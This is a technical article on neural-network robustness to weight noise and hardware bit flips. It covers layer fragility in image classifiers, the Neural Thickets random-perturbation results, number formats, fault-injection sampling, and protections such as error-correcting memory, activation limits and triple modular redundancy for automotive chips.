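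### Why σ means little on its own

Comparing two ReLU networks by adding the same noise to both, or by their values of tr(H), can give a meaningless answer.

Multiplying the input to ReLU by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. A developer can therefore multiply all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and divide the weights of the next layer by 10 without changing the network's output for any input. But the original and rescaled networks respond very differently to noise in their weights.

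As an example, suppose a network has one neuron in each of two layers and outputs w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). The input x and the correct output are both 1. In the original version both weights are 1, and in the rescaled version w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The loss is half the squared error.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Output without noise | 1 | 1 |
| Output error from noise of 0.01 on w₁ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
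| Output error from noise of 0.01 on w₂ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| tr(H) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Expected increase in loss | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The rescaled network suffers 50 times as much damage, although it computes the same function. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks*, an early study of hardware failures, shows that networks that compute the same function can also differ significantly in reliability.

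Measuring the noise as a percentage of each layer's weights removes the discrepancy. Noise of 1% is 0.1 on a weight of 10 and 0.001 on a weight of 0.1. Either change alters the output by 0.01, the same as in the original network.

*Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors* (Stevenson, Winter and Widrow, 1990) gives the probability of a wrong output as a function of the percentage change in the weights. Its networks use threshold units, whose output depends only on whether the weighted sum is above or below zero, so the overall size of the weights doesn't matter. For one such unit with many random inputs, it follows from geometry that if the random change is a fraction ρ of the weight vector's length, the output flips with probability arctan(ρ)/π. A 10% change flips the output for about 3% of input patterns, whether the unit has 500 inputs or 5,000.

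The same amount of noise can be small for one layer of an image network and large for another. In AlexNet, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.056 in the first layer and 0.0023 in the first fully connected layer. Noise with σ = 0.01 is therefore 18% of the typical weight in the first layer and more than four times the typical weight in the first fully connected layer. Measuring noise as a percentage of the typical weight is the fairer way to compare networks, but errors on a chip may not scale with weight size. If drift shifts every device by a similar amount, the smallest weights change by the largest percentage.

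### Which layers of an image classifier are fragile?

*Robustness of feedforward neural networks* (Piché, 1992) gives formulas for the variance of a network's output when its inputs and weights both contain random errors. *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* (Bernier, Lopera and colleagues, 2001) relates both kinds of error to the rise in a multilayer network's mean squared error, so an engineer can predict that rise before putting the weights on a chip.

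Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how random weight changes affect a deep image classifier. They added Gaussian noise to every weight in only one layer of a trained AlexNet. They set the noise's standard deviation, σ, relative to that of the layer's own weights, which avoids the rescaling problem. They then measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The unchanged network scored 79.1%.

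AlexNet lost less than 6% of its accuracy when noise as large as the weights was added to any single layer after the second. This is surprising because noise of that size would be as strong as the signal if a neuron's inputs were unrelated to its weights. The small loss suggests that real images produce inputs that match the learned patterns well, so the signal adds up while the noise partly cancels. Later layers can also average over many neurons whose errors are independent.

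Noise did more damage in the earlier layers. Cheney and colleagues found the same pattern when they set a random half of one layer's weights to zero:

| Layer with half its weights removed | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1% |
| First convolutional layer | 26.9% |
| Second convolutional layer | 60.7% |
| Third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer | at least 70.8% |

Removing whole filters nearly always reduced accuracy more than removing the same share of scattered weights. Removing 30% of AlexNet's first-layer filters cut its accuracy by over 70%, and removing half cut it by over 95%. By contrast, removing 80% of the weights in the first two fully connected layers cut accuracy by less than 5%. Those layers were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons at every training step, so they were prepared for missing weights.

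The first layer may be fragile because its errors pass through all the others. Cheney and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, since the damage should then keep shrinking from the third layer to the fifth, but it levels off. They suggest that later layers receive several versions of the same information, while the first layer receives only pixels. Another likely cause is that first-layer filters, like the edge filter, often have to extract a small difference between large numbers, because neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal. A slight imbalance in the filter's weights can swamp that difference.

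A layer's fragility depends on more than its position. In VGG-16, a deeper classifier, the second layer was unexpectedly robust. Noise as large as the layer's weights reduced the network's accuracy by only 3.6%, and noise twice as large reduced it by 15.3%.

These experiments also underestimate the effect of drift on an analogue chip, where every layer changes at once. Cheney and colleagues tried changing all the layers together in preliminary runs, but switched to one layer at a time because the layers reacted so differently. As a rough estimate, suppose each of 16 layers adds an independent error of 10% and keeps earlier errors the same size relative to the signal. The variances add, so the final error is 10% × √16 = 40%, and a network that tolerates 10% noise in any one layer may still fail when every layer has it.

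### Can random noise improve a network?

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 language models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 500 noisy copies of each model and counted how many did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

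Gan and Isola conclude that a large trained model is surrounded by a dense "thicket" of weight settings, each good at a particular task. These settings are sparser around small models, so finding a better one takes a systematic search.

The loss formula leaves room for such a result. Training brings a network near a minimum of the loss it was trained on, but that point needn't be a minimum for some other task. For the other task, the gradient g is not zero, and a random direction is as likely to lead downhill as uphill. With very little noise, about half of all changes should therefore help. As σ grows, curvature takes over. If its effect is close to its average, the share of changes that help is roughly:

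Φ(−σ · tr(H) / (2‖g‖))

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, which is 50% at zero and 16% at −1. So a share near 60% is less surprising than it sounds, particularly as it includes copies that only matched the original. The result that needs explaining is that noise of this size ruins nearly every copy of a small model but few copies of a large one. This comparison has the weakness described above, because Gan and Isola used the same σ for every model, whatever the size of its weights.

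They also argue that the noisy copies are specialists, because the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. They measure this as 1 minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks, and the result rises with model size. But copies that differed only by luck would also score close to 1, because their rankings would be uncorrelated. The measure can therefore rule out copies that are better at everything, but it can't distinguish specialists from chance.

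A much smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to perception. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves, then tested copies with random changes to their weights on straight lines. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, some copies continued the test line better than the original did. When it had been trained only on straight lines, the original was already nearly perfect and the changes could not improve it. A lane detector is in much the same position because it is trained on the task it performs, so random drift in its weights will probably make it worse or, at best, have no effect.

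### One random change, or the best of thousands?

The large gains in *Neural Thickets* come from a procedure called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 copies of a model, each with different random changes to its weights, scores them on 200 practice questions, keeps the best 50 and has those vote on every new question. Memory drift in a car's computer makes one random change, with no selection or vote. Learning about faults from these results therefore requires separating the effects of the random changes, the selection and the vote.

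Dufour and colleagues measured the effects of random changes, selection and voting for OLMo-3-7B on Countdown. On 200 new questions, the original model got 67.7% right. Copies with one random change averaged 69.4%, a gain of between three and four questions. The copies that had scored highest on practice questions averaged 69.7%, so selection added almost nothing. On the full test, the original scored 66.6% and a vote among 50 selected copies scored 90.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from voting.

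The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the practice questions but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck can easily create such a difference between the two leads. If 2,000 copies were equally good and their practice scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of them would still score about 10 points above the average.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, ran a similar comparison on smaller models, with 1,000 random changes for each. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

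| Task and model size | Original | Best single copy in practice | Vote among the best 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion | 0.4 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 12.2 | 14.6 | 36.0 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 15.5 | 18.9 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 43.8 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 61.5 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 39.8 | 53.6 |

Selection finds a somewhat better model in several rows, most clearly where the original could hardly do the task. But on MATH-500, the chosen copy was slightly worse than the original, while a vote among 20 such copies was far better. Voting works because the copies make different mistakes. If each copy has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 5% chance of giving each of 14 wrong ones, 20 copies give about six votes to the right answer and about one to each wrong answer.

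There is some evidence that much better single copies exist. Cendra and colleagues used a search that chose each change based on earlier scores, and once found a copy of the 3-billion-weight model that scored 34.5% on Countdown, more than twice the original's score. They didn't find another copy that good, even when they searched the same part of the weight space again. This fits better with such copies being rare than with their being densely packed.

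Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the random search on GSM8K with 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They tried 300 changes on each model, kept the best 20, and tested these on new questions. In 12 of the models, at least one change still helped, but on average only 20% of the selected changes did.

### The same gains without changing a weight

If most of the benefit comes from voting, the copies don't need different weights. Dufour and colleagues tested this by adding random numbers to the model's logits instead of changing its weights. Each copy had its own fixed list of random numbers, one for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, which made it slightly more likely to use some words and less likely to use others. Selection and voting stayed the same.

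On OLMo-3-7B, this raised the Countdown score from 66.6% to 90.7%, practically the same as noise on every weight (90.8%). It raised the MATH-500 score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise. In a larger comparison with equal search effort, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three.

Even selection was often unnecessary. Language models normally produce varied answers when they pick each word with some randomness, and a vote among 50 such answers from the unmodified OLMo-3-7B scored 92.1% on Countdown. Selection helped more with weaker models, which give many unreliable answers. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful settings may still exist near the trained weights, but RandOpt's gains are no longer evidence of them.

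Part of the improvement also came from better formatting rather than better arithmetic. Gan and Isola examined a 3-billion-weight model whose GSM8K score RandOpt had raised to 86.7%. They found that 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong.

Why would noise on billions of weights resemble a fixed preference for certain words? Suppose noise changes a layer's weights by Δ. If z is the layer's input and μ is the average of z over many inputs, the change in the layer's output is:

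Δz = Δμ + Δ(z − μ)

The term Δμ is the same for every input, and it dominates when z varies little compared with its average. Gröger and colleagues saw this when they added random low-rank changes to the weights of their 18 models. The models' internal features shifted in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine of 0.84, where 1 means identical directions. On grey road, the edge filter's weight noise likewise adds the same false signal at every position.

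Gröger and colleagues use this to explain the thickets. In their account, a large model already has many skills, and a constant push in a suitable direction is enough to bring one of them out. Random noise sometimes provides that push. Consistent with this account, the search succeeded more often for behaviours that a wide range of pushes could produce. It found a helpful change for 17% of cases in the quarter with the widest range and for none in the quarter with the narrowest.

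### Does any of this carry over to vision?

Gan and Isola also applied RandOpt to a model that answers questions about images, and its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 69.0%. But they changed only the language part, not the image encoder, so the result doesn't show how random weight changes affect perception.

Dufour and colleagues added random noise to the weights of DINOv3, an image network with 7 billion weights. They trained a new linear classifier for each noisy copy, selected the 10 best copies and combined their predictions by vote. For comparison, they added random numbers to the logits of a single classifier on the original network. They tested both methods on ImageNet and on two datasets whose test images differ systematically from the training images. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions of the world, and Waterbirds shows birds against typical and untypical backgrounds.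 The score on these two datasets is the accuracy in the worst region or group.

| Test | Original accuracy | Change with noise on all weights | Change with noise on the logits | Change with calculated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | not tested |
| FMoW, worst region | 35.1 | +1.0 | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 78.9 | +0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Even with selection and voting, noise on the weights gave almost no benefit. The last column shows why noise on the logits did. It uses no randomness, and simply adds a fixed number to the logit of each class c:

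b(c) = log(true share of class c) − log(predicted share of class c)

If 30% of the images in a region show farmland but the classifier predicts farmland for only 20%, the correction adds log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41 to the farmland logit. This recovered most of the random search's gain on FMoW and all of it on Waterbirds. The search had mainly found a better decision threshold and had not improved the network's perception. On ImageNet, the classes were already balanced, so no correction was needed.

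The 0.0 for ImageNet is the more useful number for a vehicle, but it is weak evidence that a large vision network can absorb random noise without loss. Every noisy copy received a classifier trained to fit its altered features, and the selection step could discard bad copies. In a car, drift changes the features while the detection layers stay the same. Testing the same noisy copies with the original classifier, without selecting among them, would measure the damage from drift.

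## Why can one flipped bit do more harm than noise on every weight?

Gaussian noise changes every weight a little, and most of the small errors cancel out. A bit flip changes a single weight by an amount that depends on which bit flips and on the format the chip uses to store the number. In some formats, the error can be larger than all the other numbers in the network combined.

### One weight in two formats

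Developers usually train networks in floating point, which is scientific notation in base 2. The 32-bit version has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that form a number f between 0 and 1:

w = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2^−5, so f is 0.6 and e is 122, or 01111010 in binary. The leftmost exponent bit is worth 128. If it flips from 0 to 1, e rises to 250 and the weight becomes 0.05 × 2^128, or about 1.7 × 10^37. Other flips do much less to the same weight:

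| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.05 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 1.7 × 10^37 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 3 × 10^−21, in effect zero |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.8 |
| First fraction bit | 0.034 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.05, with a change of 4 × 10^−9 |

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight, and flipping one from 1 to 0 shrinks it. Shrinking is usually harmless, since AlexNet still worked with half the weights of a later layer set to zero. The top exponent bit is the dangerous one because it is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all trained weights.

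A chip in a vehicle often uses 8-bit integers instead. It stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies that number by a scale shared by the whole layer. A scale of 1/256 covers the range from −0.5 to about 0.5, and 0.05 becomes 13, or 00001101 in binary. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it causes the largest error that one flip can cause in a weight stored this way. Here it turns 13 into 13 − 128 = −115, and the weight becomes −115/256, or about −0.45.

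### Where the huge value goes

The neuron in the noise example has 1,000 inputs of size 1 that match its pattern, and its sum is 50. The integer flip lowers that sum by 0.5, or 1%. The floating-point flip raises it to 1.7 × 10^37, which makes the other 999 products negligible.

ReLU passes this value on unchanged, and each neuron in the next layer multiplies it by its own weight. A weight of 0.05 gives about 8.5 × 10^35, while a negative weight gives the neuron a huge negative sum, which ReLU replaces with zero. The layer's outputs now depend on those few weights and hardly at all on the image. As this repeats in later layers, the network tends to give the same answer for every image that activates the damaged neuron. In a convolutional layer, something in almost every image activates the damaged filter.

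The values can also grow past 3.4 × 10^38, the largest number the format can hold. The computer then records them as infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives a special code, "not a number", and every later sum that includes this code also becomes "not a number".

Sometimes the error disappears before it reaches the output. If the damaged weight's input is zero, the product is zero too, and ReLU layers output many zeros. If the original weight was negative, the flip makes it hugely negative, and with a positive input, ReLU then only sets the neuron's output to zero. Batch normalisation doesn't limit a huge value, because it divides by a number fixed in training. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales the features of each image patch to a fixed overall size. If one of 768 features is enormous, it becomes about 28 and the others end up close to zero. This limits the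 size of the error but erases most of what the network had computed about the patch.

### How often does a random flip change the answer?

One flipped bit usually does not do more harm than noise on every weight. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated a chip running four image classifiers. In each run, they flipped one bit in the circuits that hold numbers during the calculation, either in the arithmetic units or in the buffers beside them. A review of that work, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), reports 3,000 random flips per hardware component. In 32-bit floating point, 1.62% of flips changed the top answer of a classifier called NiN, and 0.38% changed AlexNet's.

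The harmful flips were mostly in the high exponent bits, and flips from 0 to 1 did more damage than flips from 1 to 0. More than 80% of the flips that greatly changed a value also changed the classification. In 16-bit floating point, which has five exponent bits, NiN's rate fell to 0.28%. Flipping the top exponent bit in that format can multiply a small weight by 65,536, which is a large factor but far smaller than the 2^128 possible in 32-bit floating point.

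A wide numeric range makes flipped bits more harmful even in formats without exponents. Fixed-point formats put the binary point at a set position. A version with 21 bits before the point, which reaches about 2 million, had 260 times the silent error rate of a version with five, which reaches about 32. (The 2025 review calls the bits before the point exponent bits, but the widths match two fixed-point formats in the study.) Few networks need values in the millions, so the extra range mainly allows larger errors.

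A rate near 1% per flip can still be too high for a car. At its strictest level, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, suggests fewer than ten such failures per billion hours for the whole chip. For a million cars that each drive an hour a day, ten per billion hours means one failure every 100 days. Li and colleagues found that an unprotected accelerator could exceed the limit by orders of magnitude. Some buffers made the rate more than 100 times worse because the chip reads the same stored value repeatedly.

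In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues examined flips in the stored weights of 19 image classifiers. They estimated that 40–50% of the weights contain at least one bit whose flip alone would lower accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. This is compatible with the low rates above because the two studies count different things. If each vulnerable weight has one such bit among its 32, a random flip hits it about 0.45/32 = 1.4% of the time. The share of vulnerable weights is probably close to half because a flip in a negative weight often just silences a neuron. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can do the same damage with far fewer flips than random errors would take.

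### Which types of network suffer most?

*RangeGuard* (2026) tests the image classifier ResNet-50 and two Llama language models, all in a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, as many as 32-bit floating point has. ResNet-50's accuracy was essentially unchanged at bit error rates up to 10^−9. The language models were more fragile, which the paper attributes to transformers amplifying and passing on extreme values.

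Size explains at least part of this. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or 400 million bits, so a bit error rate of 10^−9 flips an average of 0.4 weight bits per copy and leaves most copies undamaged. The larger Llama model has 8 billion weights, so the same rate flips about 128 bits, eight of them top exponent bits. These counts exclude the bits that *RangeGuard* also flips in activations. A fair test of the architectures would flip the same number of bits in both networks.

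Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, compared number formats on small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and spoken keywords, with about 100 random trials per error rate. Floating-point networks did no better than guessing once the bit error rate reached around 10^−5. This is roughly the rate at which we would expect them to fail from counting the flipped bits. The standard network has about 200,000 weights when its input is a digit image, so at that rate two top exponent bits flip on average.

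Networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1 stayed usable up to a bit-flip rate of about 10^−3. The most robust design has no weights, and each of its neurons is a lookup table. A neuron with six yes-or-no inputs stores 64 answers, so one flipped bit changes the answer for only one of the 64 input patterns. These networks lost about 2% accuracy with 10% of their bits flipped and 8% with 20% flipped, while the other formats had already failed at lower rates. But Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables can replace an entire large image network.

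In the same study, a network with a layer of 1,024 neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy on digits, while one with a layer of 64 held up at the same bit error rate. The researchers attribute this to errors that accumulate as a neuron gets more inputs. The wide network also has 16 times as many weights, so it receives about eight flips in the top exponent bit on average, compared with 0.5 for the narrow one, and this may be the larger effect.

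In a transformer with one-bit weights, every flip changes a weight by the same amount, so the harm a flip does depends on where it occurs. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) describes tests that flipped 10% of the bits in one type of weight matrix at a time. The first fully connected layer was the most sensitive. More than two thirds of its outputs are normally negative, and the activation function sets them to zero. Flipped bits change the sign of some outputs, so some values that should be set to zero pass through, and some that should pass through are set to zero.

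### The expected error at a given bit error rate

For integer weights, Bacellar and colleagues derive the average squared error of a neuron's sum exactly. Let p be the bit error rate, B the number of bits per weight, and x and w the inputs and stored whole numbers:

average squared error = p(1 − p) · (4^B − 1)/3 · ‖x‖² + p² · (Σ xᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The first term comes from the random scatter of the flips. Flipping the bit worth 2^k changes the weight by 2^k. The squared change is 4^k, and summing this over all B bits gives (4^B − 1)/3. The second term arises because flips pull weights towards zero on average. For a large positive weight, the possible decreases add up to more than the possible increases. This term is tiny at low error rates.

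With eight bits and a scale of 1/256, the first term is almost (p/3)‖x‖². Gaussian noise gives σ²‖x‖², so a bit error rate of p causes about the same mean squared error in the sum as Gaussian noise with σ = √(p/3). At p = 0.001, that is σ = 0.018. Random flips in 8-bit weights are therefore much like ordinary noise, except that most of the error comes from a few weights.

For floating-point weights, the average squared error is useless as a guide to a typical run. At a bit-flip probability of p = 10^−9, one weight of 0.05 contributes about 10^65 to that average, although nearly every copy of the network has no error in that weight. The probability that at least one of N weights has its top exponent bit flipped, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is more useful.

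The shared scale is a weak point of 8-bit formats because the chip usually stores it in floating point. A flip in its top exponent bit ruins the whole layer. If the YOLOP layer with 3,456 weights used 8 bits per weight, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset would make up 0.14% of its bits, so few random flips would hit them. Protecting those 40 bits would add almost no overhead.

Depth can then amplify the error. Bacellar and colleagues assume that each layer multiplies the incoming squared error by λ² and adds a new error ν of its own. After L layers, the total is:

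ν · (1 − λ^(2L)) / (1 − λ²)

With 20 layers, this comes to about 5ν for λ = 0.9 and about 211ν for λ = 1.1. At λ = 1, the errors add up to 20ν. Real layers don't share one value of λ, but the formula shows how a small difference in gain can determine whether an error shrinks or grows.

### The same bit, a different value

The damage also depends on the number's value before the flip. The exponent bit worth 4 is 0 in the weight 0.05 and 1 in the weight 0.5, so flipping it raises 0.05 to 0.8 but lowers 0.5 to 0.03. Flipping the top exponent bit turns an activation of exactly zero into 2, an activation of 0.05 into 1.7 × 10^37, and an activation of 3 into nearly zero.

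In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected 65,536 faults into each of two exponent bits in a small image classifier. Flipping the same bit had little or no visible effect on accuracy for some ranges of the original value and caused a steep drop for others. An experiment that records only the bit position therefore averages over faults with very different effects.

### How many injections are enough?

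Testing every possible fault is rarely feasible. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, use a standard formula for the sample size n:

n = N / (1 + m²(N − 1) / (t² · q(1 − q)))

N is the number of possible faults, m is the margin of error, and q is the expected share of harmful faults. For 95% confidence, t is 1.96. If q is unknown, 0.5 is the cautious choice because it gives the largest sample. Beyond a certain layer size, the number of injections needed hardly grows. With a margin of one percentage point, a layer with 27,648 possible faults needs 7,128 injections, and one with 302 million needs 9,604.

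A margin of one percentage point is too coarse for rare but serious failures, however. If 9,604 injections produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.03%. In a layer with 302 million possible faults, that rate would mean more than 90,000 harmful ones. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 injections. The number of possible faults grows much larger when two bits flip. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) puts the number of possible double flips in one production driver-assistance system at over 53 billion.

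The margin also covers only the choice of faults, not the choice of images. Ruospo and colleagues tested a compact object detector, Tiny YOLO, on seven images to save time. Noticeably more faults were harmful on one image, a crowded scene of horses, than on the others, and in one case the damaged network's only detection was a sheep. Seven images are too few to establish how often faults would cause such errors on the road, however many faults the team injects. Ruospo and colleagues also warn that any change to the network, even a weight update, may change the result.

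*TreeFI* reduces the work by grouping values that respond alike. For each layer and bit position, the method:

1. counts how often each value occurs;
2. divides the values into ranges within which a flip causes a similar numerical change;
3. spends more injections on ranges that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict;
4. weights each range's measured failure rate by how often the range occurs.

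The table gives the number of weight injections needed for a margin of error of one point at 99% confidence. The totals are far above 9,604 because each layer and bit position needs its own estimate. DeiT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional.

| Sampling method | ResNet8, all layers | RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 753,050 | 1,108,540 | 310,446 |
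| Iterative | 1,043,629 | 1,560,584 | 694,557 |
| *TreeFI* | 79,426 | 62,063 | 48,465 |

On DeiT-Tiny, this cut the time from 101 hours with one-shot sampling to 16 hours. Bires and colleagues could check the method against a complete test only for activations in ResNet8, where 34,934 injections gave the same result as all 9.4 million, within the margin of error. For DeiT-Tiny, they could only show that the method agrees with older sampling methods.

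### Stuck bits, bursts and crashes

Most of these experiments flip bits independently, which real hardware often doesn't do. A worn-out memory cell, for example, may be stuck at 0 or 1. Ruospo and colleagues simulated such cells in Tiny YOLO and in LeNet, a small digit classifier, and found that every harmful fault was in an exponent bit. Their fault list includes both a stuck 0 and a stuck 1 for every bit. One of these always matches the stored value and changes nothing, so their failure rates should be about half what bit flips would produce.

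In LeNet, harmful faults were about 50% more common in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. Li and colleagues saw the opposite trend in AlexNet, where flips in later layers were more likely to change the answer, partly because AlexNet's early layers have a normalisation step that dampens extreme values. The faults also differ. A brief flip in an arithmetic unit corrupts one calculation, while a stuck weight corrupts every calculation that uses it.

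A single particle can also flip several neighbouring cells. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) models the lengths of these bursts with a power law. In this model, a third of strikes flip more than one bit, and the average burst length is 2.65 bits. The integer error formula assumes independent flips, so it doesn't hold exactly for bursts.

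Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired electromagnetic pulses at a small commercial vision processor running three image classifiers. Some pulses had no effect or reduced accuracy slightly. At the most sensitive spots, 18–31% of pulses cut accuracy to below 5% until they reloaded the model. Other pulses made the device hang until someone cut its power. The same pulses caused lasting corruption and hangs in different proportions across the three networks.

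Pulses also corrupted the model while the chip was idle, so checking the weights only when they are loaded would miss this damage. The percentages don't predict how often such faults occur in traffic, because the team searched for the settings and positions that did the most harm. But a simulation that flips bits in weights would not have shown the hangs.

### Error-correcting memory and checksums

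Error-correcting memory typically adds eight check bits to each 64-bit word of data, which requires 12.5% more memory. It corrects single flips and detects double flips. It can fail when three neighbouring bits flip together, so designers often assign neighbouring cells to different words, a technique called interleaving.

Ma and Bloom compared this with several other protections in small 8-bit networks that predict a number, such as a house price or the remaining life of an engine. They injected bursts and measured the extra prediction error, scaled so that the unprotected network's is 1. The figures are medians over six tasks, and lower is better.

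| Protection | Up to 1% of bits damaged | Up to all bits damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clipped activations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ranger, another activation limit | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Error-correcting memory with interleaving | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Self-repair | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Error-correcting memory is clearly the best choice while damage is light, but it is almost useless once most memory words contain several errors. Damage should stay light in a vehicle that reloads its weights regularly, unless its designers have deliberately lowered the supply voltage.

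The check bits needn't take extra space. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports that the lowest bits of the weights in three vision transformers hardly affect accuracy. A designer can overwrite one of these bits with a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in the rest of the weight is odd or even. Parity detects any single flip but can't locate it, so the chip must reload the weight or set it to zero.

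A checksum can cover a whole layer's calculation. For a layer with neurons 1 to k, the outputs before ReLU must satisfy:

z₁ + … + z_k = (w₁ + … + w_k) · x

The developer stores the sum of the neurons' weight vectors in advance. For each input, the chip checks that the input's dot product with this stored sum matches the total of its dot products with the individual weight vectors. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, this adds about 0.1% to the memory and the multiplications. The check detects a wrong weight whenever that weight's input isn't zero and the error exceeds normal rounding. It doesn't correct the weight, and a bit flip can also corrupt the stored sum.

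### Limits on activation values

Harmful flips in floating point nearly always produce extreme values, so a simple range check catches most of them. Li and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest activation in each layer during normal operation, widened that range by 10%, and treated anything outside it as an error. On average, the check caught 92.5% of the flips that would have changed the answer.

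Their later method, Ranger, corrects the value as well. If a layer's activations normally stay below 6, Ranger caps a value of 10^37 near 6, and the rest of the network can usually tolerate the remaining error. Across eight networks, this reduced harmful errors by a factor of 3 to 50 with no loss of accuracy and negligible extra computing time.

The same limits gave no protection in Ma and Bloom's tests because a flipped bit in an 8-bit weight seldom pushes an activation outside its normal range. The best protection for a floating-point network can therefore be useless once the developer converts the network to 8 bits for the car. Numerical outputs, such as the distance to an object, are also harder to protect this way than class labels, because a capped value may still shift the prediction.

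### Triplicating only the critical parts

Triple modular redundancy keeps three copies of a component and takes a majority vote. It corrects any error confined to one copy but needs 200% more hardware, so researchers look for the parts that need it most.

Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, triplicate only 1% of the weights, which adds about 2% to weight storage. They choose these weights by tracing the network's output back through the layers and calculating each weight's contribution. With these weights triplicated, AlexNet lost at most 2% accuracy on handwritten digits. When they triplicated the largest weights instead, accuracy fell below 30%.

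This test is much easier than one with random memory faults. The published algorithm injects faults only into the selected weights, which have three copies. It always flips the exponent bit worth 64, which is 1 in practically every weight below 2, so each fault shrinks a weight to almost zero. The experiment shows that the method finds weights the network needs, but not what happens when the top exponent bit flips in one of the other 99% of weights. That flip would turn even an unimportant weight of 0.001 into 3 × 10^35.

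For floating-point weights, protecting the critical bits makes more sense. Storing three copies of just the top exponent bit of every 32-bit weight would add 6.25% to storage. If all weights are below 2 in magnitude, that bit is always 0, so the chip could read it as 0 whatever is stored. This would prevent any flip from raising a weight's magnitude to 2 or more, without using extra memory.

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to latches, the small circuits that hold values during a calculation. Triplicating a latch reduces its error rate by a factor of a million but takes 3.5 times the area. They instead gave more sensitive bits stronger protection, which cut the overall latch error rate 100-fold for about 20% more latch area.

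Developers can also protect sensitive layers by choosing which chip runs them. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into each layer to measure its sensitivity, then searches for a way to divide the network between two simulated chips that balances speed, energy use and expected accuracy loss. Compared with a division chosen only for speed and energy use, this raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points across five image classifiers. Processing took 2.38% longer and used 3.34% more energy.

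### Networks that repair themselves

*BARE-AI* (2026) uses performance monitors built into the chip to detect flipped bits while the network runs, then replaces the damaged weights with an average value. It detects over 97% of faults in convolutional networks and 93% in ViT-B, a vision transformer, but only 74% in the language model BERT-Large. Accuracy returns almost to normal in the image networks. Deep language models recover only partly, because the average differs from the original weight and the remaining errors build up from layer to layer.

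Ma and Bloom instead train the network so that its weights contain enough regularity to rebuild the damaged ones. During training, a penalty pushes each neuron's list of weights towards a combination of 32 fixed wave patterns. When the network runs, the repair has four steps:

1. Rebuild the list from the wave patterns alone.
2. Compare the rebuilt list with the stored one. A corrupted weight stands out because it doesn't fit the patterns.
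3. Rebuild the list again with the suspicious weights left out, so that they can't distort the result.
4. Replace only the suspicious weights with their rebuilt values.

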